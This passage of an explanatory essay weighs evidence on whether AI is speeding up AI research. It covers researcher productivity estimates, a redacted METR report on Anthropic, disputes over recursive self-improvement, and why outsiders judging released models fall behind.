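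Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers as productive as the largest estimates require. In his earlier explanation, he had assumed that it made them seven times as fast. By Redwood's formula, this would make research 7^0.55, or about 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would slow research by the same factor, so if the sevenfold figure were true, Anthropic should prefer that loss to losing its best AI. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing the AI. He suspects that the researchers would disagree.

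OpenAI has similarly asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. Under the same assumptions, this means the newer AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may have gained less from AI than Anthropic. But this question is better than asking people how many times as productive AI makes them, because they have to think about what they would sacrifice. Tadepalli argues that wording matters too, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive would probably not claim to be 1,100% more productive, though the two mean the same.

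His evidence from Google DeepMind is weaker. He had stopped considering it a leading laboratory because he believed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models, which would keep them ahead. Then its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. If having the best model to assist AI researchers were now decisive, a company with a worse one shouldn't have caught up. But this compares only released models, as he admits, and the companies' internal models may still be far apart in ability.

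Even if AI does take over AI research soon, progress might not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks full automation of AI research is considerably closer than he had believed, but he changed his mind much less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. For progress to speed up by itself, better AI has to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research without running short of computing power, and the extra research has to lead to better AI. METR's report is strong evidence about the supply of labour. Since progress roughly doubled without an obvious shortage of computing power, the report is also evidence against some economists' prediction that such a shortage would hold back progress immediately. It doesn't rule out a later shortage, which Davidson had always thought more plausible.

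Erdil doubts the same loop. He sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself enormously within the next three years using a fixed amount of computing power, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both thought this difference was not huge, and that even at the lower figure the world would need a plan that nobody has. They more or less agree about what to do, even though they dispute the signs that AGI is near.

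A more general reason for doubt, given by the philosopher Dan Williams, is that most extraordinary predictions turn out false, and enthusiasts are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history within the next few years. This justifies starting from a low probability, but the same caution has misled people about AI before. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one that July. He remains a sceptic, but thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about how fast and how far AI will go, and that none of these arguments can rule out that they are right about the speed and extent too.

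### What outsiders can't see

When Dwarkesh Patel explained why he expected superintelligence by 2030, a reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI all day. The reader had such a job, and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In his reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that a system like GPT-6 cannot yet automate all white-collar work, and says that models' poor ability to learn on the job does limit them.

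The reader and METR could both be right, because he was judging released models by his own work, while METR was judging Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks and had data on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, including the latest unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, adds that companies can also run their models with far more computing power than any customer buys.

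When AI progress speeds up, outsiders fall further behind the newest models, even if companies release models as promptly as before. Suppose a company releases each model six months after building it. If progress becomes twice as fast, those six months contain as much progress as a year did before, and if it becomes four times as fast, they contain as much as two years did. People who judge AI by released models would then be most out of date when it was changing fastest, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

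Redactions add to the problem because, according to Cotra, the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. She didn't see the full report, so she had to take her METR colleagues' word for this. A company would redact much the same things whether it wanted to hide good news from rivals or weak evidence from critics. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress should demand the full report, which would let at least some people outside Anthropic and METR read it.

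More access would narrow the disagreement but probably wouldn't end it. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very unsure how to put it all together. They had to argue about what they were seeing, even though METR's researchers had the best view of AI progress of any outsiders so far and Anthropic's were doing the work themselves.
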